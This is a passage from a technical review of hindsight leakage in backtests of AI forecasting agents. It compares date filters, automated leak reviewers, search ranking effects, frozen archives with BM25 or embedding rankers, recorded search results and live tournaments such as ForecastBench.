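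The newer ranker might also be better at finding relevant evidence, so, as with summarisers, the comparison needs a second set of questions whose outcomes neither ranker could have learned. Researchers could use both rankers to search for evidence on questions still open at *T*, wait for the outcomes, and subtract any advantage the newer ranker has on these questions from its advantage on the old ones. This may subtract slightly too much, because the newer ranker also has information about recent names and events, which is legitimately useful for the open questions.

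Nobody outside Google can run its 2022 ranker, so for old questions researchers would have to use a substitute, such as an embedding model from before *t*. For new questions, they could save the top 100 results for each query, including the text of every page, while the question is open, and repeat the query on the same engine after the outcome. The forecaster would then forecast twice from the saved text of ten of those pages, selected once using the original ranking and once using the new one.

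The order of search results normally changes somewhat over time. Tao and colleagues found that 71% of the web addresses in a question's second collection, two days after the first, were new. Part of that change came from newly published pages and newly written queries, but it still shows that a difference between two result lists is not by itself evidence of hindsight. Another search shortly before the outcome would help measure the normal change. If the forecaster improves only with the order from after the outcome, hindsight is the likely reason.

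This design would underestimate the full effect because it leaves out pages outside the original top 100. A little-read warning about a bank's bonds might have ranked 400th before the bank failed and third afterwards. The researchers could save more results, but search services limit how many they return.

Such a test would also need more questions than the existing studies used. Suppose the change in score from reordering has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, which is lower than before because the two lists share many pages. Detecting an average effect of 0.03 with 80% probability would then take about 90 questions, and an effect of 0.015 would take about 350.

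El Lahib and colleagues have released their queries and page addresses, so other researchers could reorder the clean pages with an older ranker and give the forecaster only the top ten from each order. However, Google chose those pages at *T*, so the test would capture only part of the selection effect.

ForecastGym makes a better comparison possible, because Exa was one of the four services whose live results Tao and colleagues recorded in September 2026. Researchers could send the same queries to Snapshot, set to the moment of each recording, and compare the forecasts. Both sets of results should contain only text from before the event, so consistently better forecasts with Snapshot would suggest that hindsight affects which pages it selects. This evidence would not be conclusive, because Snapshot's store of old pages may differ from the index that Exa searched at the time. Restricting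 the comparison to pages that appear in both would remove much of that difference.

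## What filters and automated reviewers can remove

Since text from after the forecast date seems to cause most of the measured inflation, developers have focused on removing it. They usually combine a date filter with a list of blocked sites, a language model that checks each result for later information, and data tools that return nothing from after the forecast date.

### Four layers of filtering

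*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes BLF, a forecaster that uses all four. Its main test covered 400 ForecastBench questions with forecast dates of 26 October and 9 November 2025.

BLF first applies a date filter to its search results. Without it, BLF would have to retrieve many more pages and discard most of them. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then reads what remains and drops any result whose content is from after the forecast date, regardless of the date the search engine gave it.

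The third layer limits the data tools, so that a request for share prices returns figures only up to the forecast date and a request for a Wikipedia page returns a revision from before it. Statistics that agencies revise can still leak later information, because a series that stops in October 2025 can contain figures corrected in 2026. The fourth layer blocks web addresses that might show the outcome, such as the question's own page on a prediction market.

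BLF's models, including the one that summarises pages, all have stated training cutoffs before the forecast dates. None of the four layers would catch hindsight in queries and summaries, but these cutoffs reduce it.

Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, audited the second layer by rereading 2,272 results from the October questions. It found later information in 341 of them, or 15%. Gemini had dropped 320 of these and kept 21, which made up 1.5% of the results BLF read. But Gemini had also dropped 577 results Grok labeled clean, almost two-thirds of everything it removed.

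No human checked these verdicts, and both models made mistakes. Gemini dropped a page on the climate of Dijon because it mentioned June 2025 in a general description of the season. Grok flagged a page on the conflict in Ethiopia because it linked to a later report, although the link's title was the only later text on the page.

A low leak rate per result can still affect many questions. BLF kept about 18 results for each question that used web search, and Grok flagged at least one of them for 14 of the 76 questions, or 18%. In tests by El Lahib and colleagues, strongly leaking pages improved the Brier score by 0.134. If the flagged results had helped as much on those 14 questions, the average Brier score across all 76 would have improved by 0.184 × 0.134 = 0.025. The true figure is probably much smaller, since some flags were false alarms and others may have marked only weak hints.

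### How many leaks a reviewer misses

Alur and colleagues used a language model to audit their search results after the forecasts were made, and they checked its work by hand. The model received the question, the correct answer, the forecast and the material used to make it. It could also run searches to find out when something became public.

It flagged 236 of 4,411 search results, or 5.35%. Alur and colleagues then examined 502 results themselves:

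| | Contained later information | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 16 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 412 |

Only 16 of the 81 flags checked in the sample were correct, which suggests that about 47 of the 236 flagged results really leaked. The model flagged 16 of the 25 leaks in the sample, or 64%, which implies a total of about 47/0.64 = 73 leaks. By this estimate, about 1.65% of the 4,411 results contained foreknowledge.

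This estimate is probably too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5.35% of all results, so the sample overstates the share of leaks that the model catches. It is safer to estimate leaks separately for flagged and unflagged results. Of the 421 unflagged results in the sample, 9 leaked, and the same rate among all 4,175 unflagged results would mean about 89 missed leaks. Adding the 47 correct flags gives about 136 leaks, or 3.1% of all results, of which the model would have caught only about a third. Because this estimate rests on nine missed leaks, the true share of results that leak could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 5%.

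Both estimates are far below the rates found for unreviewed search, but the rate also depends on which model is forecasting. Alur and colleagues tried several models on 1,610 prediction-market questions. gpt-oss-120b, the model that El Lahib and colleagues used, appeared to be the best, with a Brier score of 0.108. The runner-up scored 0.120 and the market scored 0.111. The audit then found foreknowledge in 17% of gpt-oss-120b's news queries, affecting 57% of the questions, and Alur and colleagues dismissed the result as illusory. A developer therefore cannot assume that a search service's leak rate measured with one model will hold for another.

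### Reviewers that know the answer

A reviewer given the outcome can recognise a leak even on an undated page. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built such a filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*. One language model checks the titles and snippets from each search, and another checks every page the forecaster opens. Both receive the question, the forecast date and the true answer. They remove anything with a date after the cutoff and anything that states or strongly implies the answer, regardless of its date.

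Five models answered 61 resolved questions from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark with a 100-point scale. They scored between 48 and 69 with unrestricted web access, and between 23 and 35 with the filter on. Individual models' scores fell by 25 to 37 points. The fall shows how often the models had been looking up the answer, but it does not measure the amount of later information that got past the filter, or how much the filter adds to an ordinary date restriction.

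Chai and colleagues also labelled 150 outputs from each tool without looking at the filter's decisions. The filter caught 24 of 26 leaks in search results and all 41 in opened pages. Because 41 is a small sample, the filter could still miss up to about 7% of leaking pages. One of the two leaks it missed concerned which film would top a US box-office chart in March 2026. The search engine dated the result to April 2019, but the snippet listed *Hoppers*, the correct answer, first for the previous weekend.

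The filter also blocked 14 clean pages. One was a *Variety* article, published two days before the Oscar nominations, that predicted a Best Picture nomination for *Bugonia*. A forecaster at the time would have wanted to read it, but the filter removed it because the prediction matched the outcome.

Chai and colleagues argue that blocking too much is safer than blocking too little, because a forecaster can usually find the same background elsewhere but has no reason to keep thinking once it has seen the answer. They also report a correlation of 0.92 between filtered scores and scores on live questions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 11 data points come from repeated runs of only five methods, four of them built on the same model. The correlation would also stay the same if leaks raised every method's score by ten points.

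### Reviewed web search compared with an archive

Wang and colleagues gave their automated reviewer the forecast date and the page, but not the question or the answer. The reviewer removes menus and boxes of related stories, then assesses whether the remaining article could have been public by the forecast date. If that is unclear, it can run two searches and read three pages to check. It withholds the whole page if any later information remains or the timing is still unclear.

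The reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When the same model reread 3,087 pages with more reasoning, it reached the same decision on 95.7% of them and found later information in only 14 pages that it had passed. The second reading measures only the reviewer's consistency, because a model that cannot recognise a certain kind of leak will probably miss it both times.

A comparison with an archive provides a more independent check. Eight models answered 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026, once using reviewed web search and once using only stored news and Wikipedia pages from before that date. Wang and colleagues report the results on the Brier Index:

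> Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √*B*)

where *B* is the average Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, so higher is better. At the level of the leading models, around 57, one point on the index is worth a little under 0.009 on the Brier score.

All eight models did better with reviewed web search than with the archive, but by at most 1.5 points (about 0.012 on the Brier score). On the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting, the average lead was 0.92 points (95% interval 0.12 to 1.77). Tao and colleagues found an improvement of 0.087 on the Brier score with Tavily's date filter, about ten times this average lead.

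Wang and colleagues conclude that missed leaks account for at most the small lead. That follows only if the web pages would have been at least as useful as the archive without any hindsight:

> lead of web search = advantage of its legitimate evidence + hindsight in its results

Legitimate web evidence can be worth less than the archive. If it was worth one point less, a lead of 0.92 points would mean that hindsight was worth 1.92.

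The results by subject suggest that the first term was positive. Web search had its clearest lead on health, technology and culture questions, for which company and regulator websites matter and a news archive has gaps. But companies also update their pages after a launch or an approval, so missed leaks could produce the same pattern. For example, web search consistently did better on whether the Kimi K3 model would be released by the end of July.

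An earlier set of 232 questions, with a forecast date of 1 March 2026, gives some reassurance about the reviewer. Three models again did about one point better with reviewed web search than with the archive. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, came out in September, so its searches could draw on at least six months of writing from after the forecast date. It scored 53.6 with reviewed search and 54.1 with no search. If many answers had slipped past the reviewer, search should have helped.

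The lead also includes any effect of ranking, because Google ordered the web results at the retrieval date *T*, whereas the archive's ranking used only word statistics from before the forecast date *t*. The small lead suggests that ranking leakage was modest too, at least over a few months and for forecasters that could make many searches. It provides little evidence about questions from several years ago.

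### Why ranking leakage passes review

A reviewer decides about one page at a time. If *R* is the list of results that the engine returns at *T*, the forecaster reads

> { *d* in *R* : the reviewer passes *d* }

If every page in *R* is old and unaltered, even a perfect reviewer passes them all, and the forecaster receives exactly the list that the later engine chose.

The little-read warning about the regional bank's bonds, for example, should pass review whether the bank later fails or survives, because the clue to the outcome is the warning's search rank, which does not appear on the page.

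Even a reviewer who saw the whole list together could not tell whether it leaned toward one outcome because of hindsight or had already leaned that way at *t*. Shuffling the results would hide their order, but the later search engine would still have determined which ten were returned.

Filtering can do more about how results are presented. Wang and colleagues discard the search engine's titles, snippets and dates because it generates them at *T*. The forecaster instead sees sentences that the reviewer copied from the page without knowing the query or the question. The reviewer is a present-day model, but it cannot tailor its selection to the outcome of a question it has not seen. The pages are still the engine's top hits.

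### How removing pages can tilt the evidence

Deleting a leaking page does not restore what a forecaster would have seen at *t*. Paleka and colleagues point out that if someone has updated the page since *t*, deleting it also removes the earlier version, which may have been misleading. A forecaster at the time might have read that version and made a mistake that the forecaster in the backtest avoids.

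Suppose that at *t* there are twenty articles on whether a product will ship by June, ten expecting it on time and ten expecting a delay. Once the outcome is known, publishers correct 60% of the articles that proved wrong and update 20% of those that proved right. A perfect reviewer then deletes every changed page. Four wrong articles and eight right ones remain. None contains later text, but two-thirds of them favour the true outcome.

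A filter that knows the answer can tilt the evidence the other way. If it deletes four of the ten correct predictions because they match the outcome, as it did with the *Bugonia* article, only six remain against ten wrong ones. For a forecaster that reports the share of articles on each side, the scores would be:

| Evidence | Right | Wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles as of *t* | 10 | 10 | 0.250 |
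| Updated articles deleted | 8 | 4 | 0.111 |
| Some correct predictions deleted | 6 | 10 | 0.391 |

The numbers are invented, and the first bias could run the other way if owners are more eager to add "as we predicted" to the articles that proved right. A developer cannot assume the two biases cancel out, because each depends on the subject and on who maintains the pages.

Missing pages can also hint at the outcome. When Chai and colleagues' filter blocks a page, the forecaster receives a notice that access is restricted. If the page's title suggests that it contains a prediction, the forecaster might infer that the prediction came true. Wang and colleagues hide the reason by returning the same error whether a page is withheld, blocked or unavailable. But they do not replace withheld search results, so an unusually short list of results could still suggest that people wrote a lot about the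 subject later.

Replacing an updated page with its earlier version is better than deleting it. BLF and the system from Wang and colleagues both do this for Wikipedia, which keeps every revision. For most other sites, this requires an archived copy.

### Correcting the score instead

A developer could also leave the leaking pages in place and adjust the score afterwards. The simplest adjustment is

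> adjusted score = observed score + share of questions with a leak × average benefit of a leak

where the benefit is the amount by which a leak lowers the Brier score.

Alur and colleagues tested how sensitive their score was to leaks, but did not estimate the benefit. Removing every flagged response changed the score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% for any question with five or more flags gave 0.1166. They call this the worst case, but a question with only one flagged result would have kept its original forecast, even if that result stated the answer.

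Both tests also leave in the leaks that the model missed, which may be two-thirds of the total. If those leaks helped about as much as the flagged ones, correcting for all the leaks would change the score by only about 0.0006, three times 0.0002. The conclusion that leaked text made little difference to this system therefore looks sound, unless the missed leaks were unusually informative.

Estimating the benefit of a leak directly is harder, because inaccurate flags remove most of the difference in scores between flagged and unflagged questions. Suppose each question has one search result and a leak improves the score by 0.10. With the error rates from Alur and colleagues' audit, 19.8% of flagged results and 2.1% of unflagged ones really leak, so the two groups' scores would differ by only 0.10 × (0.198 − 0.021) = 0.018. A developer who used that figure as the benefit would correct for less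 than a fifth of the leak's effect. Dividing it by 0.177, the difference between the two leak rates, gives the correct benefit if the error rates are accurate.

Questions with leaks may also differ in difficulty from questions without them. Events that attract a lot of later writing are more likely to produce leaks, and they may have been easier or harder to predict from the start. El Lahib and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same questions with and without the leaking pages.

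An adjustment of this kind corrects only for leaks that the flags can identify, namely later text in the search results. Suppose ranking leakage improves every score by 0.015, whether or not the question has a flagged page. Comparing questions with and without flagged pages cancels out this effect, so the adjusted score is still 0.015 too good. The same is true of hindsight in query suggestions, summaries and the forecaster's training. Correcting for ranking would require a separate estimate of its effect, B(*t*, *t*) − B(*t*, *T*) in the earlier notation.

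## Search systems that exclude later knowledge

To remove the hindsight that passes review, developers need a search system that chooses pages using only what existed at *t*. They have tried four designs, which hold different parts of the search fixed:

| Design | Page text | Choice and order of pages | Snippets, summaries and suggestions | Can the forecaster make new searches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
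| Stored pages, live search | As stored before the outcome | Present-day engine chooses among the stored pages | Language model writes new snippets; no suggestions | Yes |
| Frozen corpus with its own ranker | As stored | Free of hindsight only if the ranker's training data and word counts end before *t* | Excerpts from stored text; no suggestions | Yes |
| Recorded results | As returned at *t* | As at *t* | As returned at *t*, if recorded | No |
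| Live forecasting | Current | Current | Current | Yes, until the forecast is due |

### Stored pages ordered by live search

Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025), in *Bench to the Future*, introduced a set of resolved questions, each with an offline collection of tens of thousands of web pages. FutureSearch, the company behind it, scraped the pages when it created the questions, so the outcome could not affect their text or the decision to store them. Its search tool, RetroSearch, is supposed to feel like Google to the forecaster. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, describe how it handles a query:

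1. RetroSearch sends the query to Serper, which returns Google's current results.
2. It looks for a copy of each result among its stored pages and in other archives.
3. It drops every result for which it has no copy.
4. A language model writes a new snippet for each remaining page, based on a sample from its first 5,096 characters.
5. RetroSearch returns the list in Google's format.

This removes most content leaks, because a page written after the scraping has no stored copy. It also removes most of the hindsight from snippets. The snippet writer is given only the start of each page, so its snippets can't include a revealing paragraph from further down. Bosse and colleagues used an April 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could not have been trained on the outcomes of later events.

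The ranking, however, is still Google's at *T*. Suppose a search for the regional bank returns 20 results. If the bank has failed, 15 of them might be new articles about the failure, and the little-read warning about its bonds might rank first among the five old pages that remain. If the bank has survived, perhaps only five results are new, and the warning is not among the 15 old ones. The forecaster could therefore infer something about the outcome from the warning's position and the length of the list, even though every page is a copy from before the outcome.

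Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the order of live results could leak information and might subtly influence the agent. They did not try to prevent this because they assumed the effect was minimal, but said they planned to study it. Yet FutureSearch itself lists "what results are returned" among the leaks in date-filtered Google searches.

FutureSearch's later benchmarks are larger, but its public descriptions don't show that it has replaced the live ranking. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) present a second edition with 1,417 questions from October 2025 and about 10,100 stored pages per question. They say that agents research the questions offline. But the benchmark still uses RetroSearch, and according to FutureSearch's benchmark website, a RetroSearch query begins with a live Serper search, so only the stored pages seem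 to be offline.

It is less clear how the third edition ranks search results. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) calls RetroSearch "a search engine over a copy of the internet that has stopped moving" and says that the server enforces each question's cutoff date, whatever the agent asks for. That could describe either a fully offline ranker or a live ranking of stored pages.

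Liptay and colleagues' results allow a rough check on how much the live ranking matters. They tested four models both with the models' own research through RetroSearch and with summaries that an earlier project had prepared from the live web, apparently while the questions were still open. Only the forecasts made with RetroSearch could have benefited from later ranking.

| Model | Brier score with RetroSearch | Brier score with earlier summaries |
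|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Two of the four models did slightly worse with RetroSearch than with the summaries, and RetroSearch's average advantage was only about 0.006, most of it from Opus. If later ranking gave the answers away, all four should have done much better with RetroSearch. Liptay and colleagues attribute Opus's gain to information that the summaries had missed. But the comparison can't rule out a modest ranking effect, because the summaries may have contained better research than some of the models could do themselves, which would hide any advantage the models got from later ranking.

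Wildman and colleagues also report that their results were comparable to those of forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were then open. FutureSearch describes the check as a comparison of rankings, which were similar in both settings. Similar rankings are reassuring for anyone choosing between two forecasters, but they are weaker evidence about absolute scores, because a leak that improved every forecaster's score by 0.02 would leave their order unchanged.

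### Ranking by word counts

To remove present-day ranking altogether, a developer can store the pages in a frozen corpus and rank them with separate software. One of the simplest good rankers is BM25, which scores a document *D* by how often it contains the words of the query *Q*:

> score(*D*, *Q*) = Σ IDF(*w*) × *f* × (*k* + 1) / [*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × |*D*|/*L*)]

The sum covers each word *w* in the query, and *f* is the number of times *w* appears in the document. |*D*| is the document's length and *L* is the average length in the corpus, so a long document scores lower than a short one with the same number of matches. The constants *k* and *b* are often 1.2 and 0.75. With these values, a word that appears once in a document of average length contributes 1 × IDF, and a word that appears ten times contributes only 1.96 × IDF.

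IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

> IDF(*w*) = ln[1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)]

Here *N* is the number of documents in the corpus and *n* is the number that contain *w*. BM25 doesn't use links, clicks or learned associations, so a name's later fame can't affect the ranking through them. But *N*, *n* and *L* are all computed from the corpus, so later events can change them if the corpus extends past *t*.

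For example, suppose a forecaster in late 2019 searches an archive for "coronavirus tourism". The archive holds a million articles from before *t*. Of these, 50 mention "coronavirus" and 20,000 mention "tourism", so the two words have weights of 9.89 and 3.91. An article of average length that mentions only "coronavirus", once, ranks well above one that mentions only "tourism".

Suppose the archive also holds a million later articles, and "coronavirus" appears in 400,000 of the two million and "tourism" in 40,000. The weight of "tourism" is still 3.91, but the weight of "coronavirus" has dropped to 1.61. If the search program computes its word counts over the whole archive and then hides everything after *t*, the tourism article comes first, so the order of two articles published before *t* depends on the pandemic.

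In this case hindsight would probably hurt the forecaster by ranking the more useful article lower, whereas a ranker that has learned which subjects became important would probably help. A distortion that makes the score worse is still an error, because a backtest is supposed to reproduce search as it worked at *t*.

Search programs commonly compute word counts once for the whole index, so a date filter alone does not stop later documents from affecting the ranking. Fixing this takes little computation because the counts can be summed across days. A developer can store the number of documents, their total length and the count for each word separately for each day, then sum the days up to *t*. The archive that Wang and colleagues compared with reviewed web search limits its word statistics in this way.

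BM25 matches words rather than meanings, so a search for "interest rate rise" can miss an article headlined "Fed hikes again". Paleka and colleagues suggest the closely related method TF-IDF as a remedy for ranking leakage, but warn that it may make retrieval much worse. An AI agent can partly compensate by trying several phrasings, but if the model writing them was trained after the event, its choice of words can reintroduce hindsight.

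### Embeddings trained before the forecast date

The other remedy Paleka and colleagues suggest is an older embedding model, which can match "rate rise" with "hike" because it compares meanings.

The developer runs the old model on every document in the corpus and on each new query. All of the model's training must have ended before *t*, including the training of any language model it was built on and any later tuning on users' searches. If the developer doesn't know when training ended, they can safely use the model's release date instead, as with a query writer.

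This lowers search quality more the further back *t* is. For a question from spring 2026, the developer can use a model released in mid-2025, which is still fairly modern. For a question from early 2018, the developer would have to fall back on methods such as word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013. Word2vec gives each word a single list of numbers, whatever the context, so "Wagner" the composer and "Wagner" the mercenary company get the same list.

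An old embedding model also handles new names badly, which can make a backtest understate how well the forecaster could have done. If a company became well known six months before *t* and the model is two years older, a search engine at *t* would have handled the name better than the model does. A developer could combine the two remedies, using an old embedding model to match meaning and BM25 to match exact names.

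### Three frozen archives and their rankers

Hindcast, Forecast-Dojo and FutureSim all rank documents in frozen archives with Qwen3 embedding models. Alibaba's Qwen team released these models in June 2025, so they are safe for forecast dates after that month but not necessarily for earlier ones.

| System | Archive | Ranker | Forecast dates tested | Is the embedding model older? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
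| Hindcast | Reddit, January 2024 to January 2026 | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | The day before each market closed, up to 31 January 2026 | Only for dates after June 2025 |
| Forecast-Dojo | News, March 2025 to May 2026 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | March to May 2026 | Yes |
| FutureSim | News, January 2023 to March 2026 | Qwen3 8B embeddings with keyword search | December 2025 to March 2026 | Yes |

Ye and colleagues built Hindcast from monthly copies of 20 Reddit communities, with about 221,000 posts and 18 million comments. The forecaster searches the posts by meaning and can then open their comment threads. The database checks the creation time of every item it returns, even when the forecaster looks up a comment directly, so the forecaster cannot see later replies to a post from before *t*.

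Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine open-weight models used as forecasters, most of all Qwen3-32B, which went from 0.234 to 0.179. Ye and colleagues say the system can replay a market at any past date. For a forecast date in 2024, however, the Reddit text would predate the forecast, but the ranker could have learned from text written a year later. Preventing this would require an older embedding model or BM25.

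*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 18.8 million news articles from CC-News, a public collection that the Common Crawl project gathers from news sites. The forecaster can search them, read full articles and run calculations. The system removes articles dated after *t* before it ranks the rest. All 230 evaluation events began at least eight months after the release of the embedding model.

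Research tools improved the scores of all 12 models tested. The best model scored 0.546, worse than the market's 0.498. These scores are not comparable with the others here, because most of the questions had more than two possible answers. With tools, the average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, while without them it stayed about the same. This would be expected if the forecasters were using news as it arrived. If the archive had been leaking outcomes throughout, the early forecasts should have been nearly as good as the late ones.

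*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the news one day at a time from a local archive, which the team chose after finding problems with date filtering in services such as Brave. The archive held 7.12 million CC-News articles when the agents started on 24 December 2025, and another 244,000 arrived over the following 88 days. Agents could revise their answers to 330 questions as often as they liked.

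The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, gave the right answer as its first choice on 25% of the questions. Several others scored below zero on a scale where declining to answer scores 0 and a confident correct answer scores 1. These low scores make it unlikely that answers were readily available in the archive, but because the questions had no list of options, they don't prove that the archive is free of later information.

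FutureSim's search returns five passages of 512 tokens each. The agents can also open or search the article files directly, which are stored in folders by date. Any bias in the ranker therefore matters less than it would if the agents could see only those five passages.

The keyword half of the search still needs date-limited word counts. Although the new articles made up only 3.3% of the final archive, they could greatly change the IDF of a rare name. If a politician's name appeared in ten articles before the simulation started and 2,000 during it, counting over the whole archive would lower the name's IDF from 13.4 to 8.2.

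### Archives and questions chosen after the event

A ranker from before *t* can only rank the pages in the archive. If somebody assembled or pruned the archive after *t*, the outcome may have affected which pages it contains.

RetroSearch's store is fairly safe in this respect because FutureSearch scraped its pages before the questions resolved. A crawler that collects news as it appears is safe for the same reason, and the risk comes from later processing.

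Ye and colleagues removed Reddit posts with a voting score below 5 or fewer than three comments. Suppose two posts predict different winners of an election, and each has a score of 4 the day before. After the result, readers upvote the correct one, raising its score to 6. If the archive recorded the scores after that, the filter would keep the correct post and remove the wrong one. The archive comes from copies described as captured at posting time, so the delay between posting and capture may be short, but it cannot have been zero, since a brand-new post has no comments. Removing deleted posts could have a similar effect if people tend to delete predictions that failed.

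Forecast-Dojo removes duplicates, including articles with the same title within a seven-day window. This is harmless if the earliest copy stays. But if a copy from after *t* replaces one from before *t*, the backtest loses news that was public on the forecast date.

It also dates articles by the publication or modification time that the page reports, and uses the crawl time only when neither is available. An article published on 1 June, updated on 9 June and crawled on 10 June could therefore be dated 1 June but contain the text as updated on 9 June. Using the crawl time for every article would prevent this, but would make each article available slightly late.

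The choice of questions can matter more than any of this. Hindcast includes only markets for which the archive holds strong evidence. To find them, Ye and colleagues had a language model search for posts on both sides and rate how well they supported the side that turned out to be right. Evidence against that side lowered the rating. They wanted questions that Reddit users had discussed, but the test may also have excluded markets where the posts favored the wrong side.

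Suppose the archive favours the correct side in 60 of 100 markets and the wrong side in the other 40. A forecaster that always gives 70% to the favoured side has a Brier score of 0.250. If the test removes 30 of the 40 misleading markets, the same forecaster scores 0.147 on the remaining 70. It then appears to have skill that it lacks, even though no post is from after *t* and the ranker may use no later information.

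Forecast-Dojo could have the opposite problem. It drops events where the market was already nearly certain of what then happened. If the market gave each of 100 events a 95% probability, about 95 would occur. Dropping those would leave about five surprises, on which the market would score badly. The rule is meant to avoid trivial questions, but one that doesn't depend on the outcome would be safer, such as dropping every event with a market probability above 95% or below 5%.

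FutureSim's questions are written from news articles about the events in question. Paleka and colleagues point out that news mostly reports things that happened, so questions written from it can reveal what to expect. They found that even weak classifiers could answer the yes-or-no questions in one such dataset with more than 80% accuracy. One of those questions was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. FutureSim's questions are open-ended, so a forecaster can't simply guess "yes", but it may still infer from the wording that something newsworthy occurred.

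### Recording the results while the question is open

Recording preserves what the search engine returned at *t*, whereas a frozen corpus replaces that engine with a different one. Tao and colleagues began recording search results for ForecastGym on 14 September 2026. Every two days, they searched for evidence on 150 open questions using four commercial search services, Serper, Tavily, Exa and Parallel. They stored each result with its source, query and retrieval time. Over 14 days they collected about 131,000 results in 614 evidence states, each containing everything collected for one question at one time.

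At each collection time, a language model wrote up to four queries about how the question would be settled, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and why the likely outcome might not occur. If a service's results didn't cover one of these topics, the model could send that service up to two more queries. When a collection ran late, Tao and colleagues marked it as missed instead of reconstructing it afterwards.

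In the earlier notation, the record is S(Q, W_t), produced by both the engine and the web as they were at *t*. If a service returned a page on 20 September, the page's text was available that day, even if the page has a wrong date or none. The links, clicks and trained models behind the ranking also date from that day. The search date matters a lot, since scores improved sharply when Tao and colleagues reran some of the searches after settlement.

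Once the outcomes are known, a forecaster reads the states in chronological order without any live search. Tao and colleagues first merge near-duplicate results and hide any that show the question's market price, which a model could copy, or that are dated later than the state. The forecaster sees all the remaining results regardless of their search rank, so their original order matters little. The replay still preserves the original selection of results, which would be impossible to recreate later.

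Replaying recorded searches is faithful to the old results, but it can't return results for new queries. Suppose none of the recorded queries mentioned the regional bank's bond holdings, and the article warning about them did not appear in the results. A better forecaster might try to search for it, but the replay would give it the same evidence as a forecaster that didn't try.

This is a serious limitation because forecasters seem to lose the most in searching. In states where a model did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the model had not received as to misreading. Changing the search service moved a model's score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Recorded results work very well for comparing how models read evidence, but they cannot test whether one model would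 have searched better than another.

A developer could search within the record instead. Each state holds about 213 results on average across the four services, and one of ForecastGym's variants already lets the forecaster use BM25 to search everything recorded so far. But this finds only pages that an earlier query returned. Recording more queries, or the top 100 results for each, would make more pages searchable but cost more.

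Little hindsight remains in such a record. Tao and colleagues chose the questions while they were open and dropped those priced below 10% or above 90%, a rule that does not depend on the outcome. They scored 144 of the remaining 150, leaving out one that was cancelled and five that had not yet settled. These later exclusions could introduce some hindsight because delayed or disputed outcomes may differ from ordinary ones, but six questions out of 150 can't change much.

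The record also becomes outdated as newer models are released. Tao and colleagues evaluate a model only on batches of questions that opened after its release, so a model released in 2027 would need a new batch. Frozen archives have the same problem, because a model's training data can include the answer even when the search results don't. In the second edition of Bench to the Future, Liptay and colleagues report that forecasts by Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, seemed to draw on knowledge from after October 2025.

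### Forecasting questions that are still open

In live forecasting, the search happens on the same date as the forecast, so neither the pages nor the way the search engine selects and presents them can reflect later events.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known example. According to FutureSearch, which competes in it, AI systems forecast hundreds of unresolved questions and a public leaderboard ranks them on a version of the Brier Index. The index adjusts for question difficulty, which helps compare systems that forecast at different times.

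This protection applies only to live forecasts. Alur and colleagues, among others, have used resolved ForecastBench questions for backtests, and a system that searches the web for those questions today is exposed to every leak described so far. A live result counts only if the forecaster finishes its searches and submits its answer before the outcome becomes public.

A kind of hindsight can return when a developer enters ten bots and later publishes the score of whichever did best. If the bots were equally good and their average scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of the ten would appear about 0.008 better than it was. Developers can prevent this by naming their main entry in advance.

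The larger drawback is the wait for questions to resolve. By then, the news, the question mix and the competing systems have all changed, and nobody can rerun last quarter's forecasts with a new prompt. By contrast, FutureSearch can use its own benchmark of stored pages to test a change on 1,907 questions within hours, for about $2,000.

Detecting small differences between forecasters also requires many questions. FutureSearch compared its system with the best single-model agent on 1,810 shared questions and found a lead of 0.010, with an interval of about ±0.003. With 300 questions, roughly a season of a live tournament, the interval would be about ±0.007, and with 100 it would be ±0.013, too wide to tell whether the lead was real. FutureSearch therefore develops its forecaster on resolved questions and uses live tournaments as the final test. A team that works this way can also save its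 search results during each live round and use them as recorded evidence once the questions resolve.
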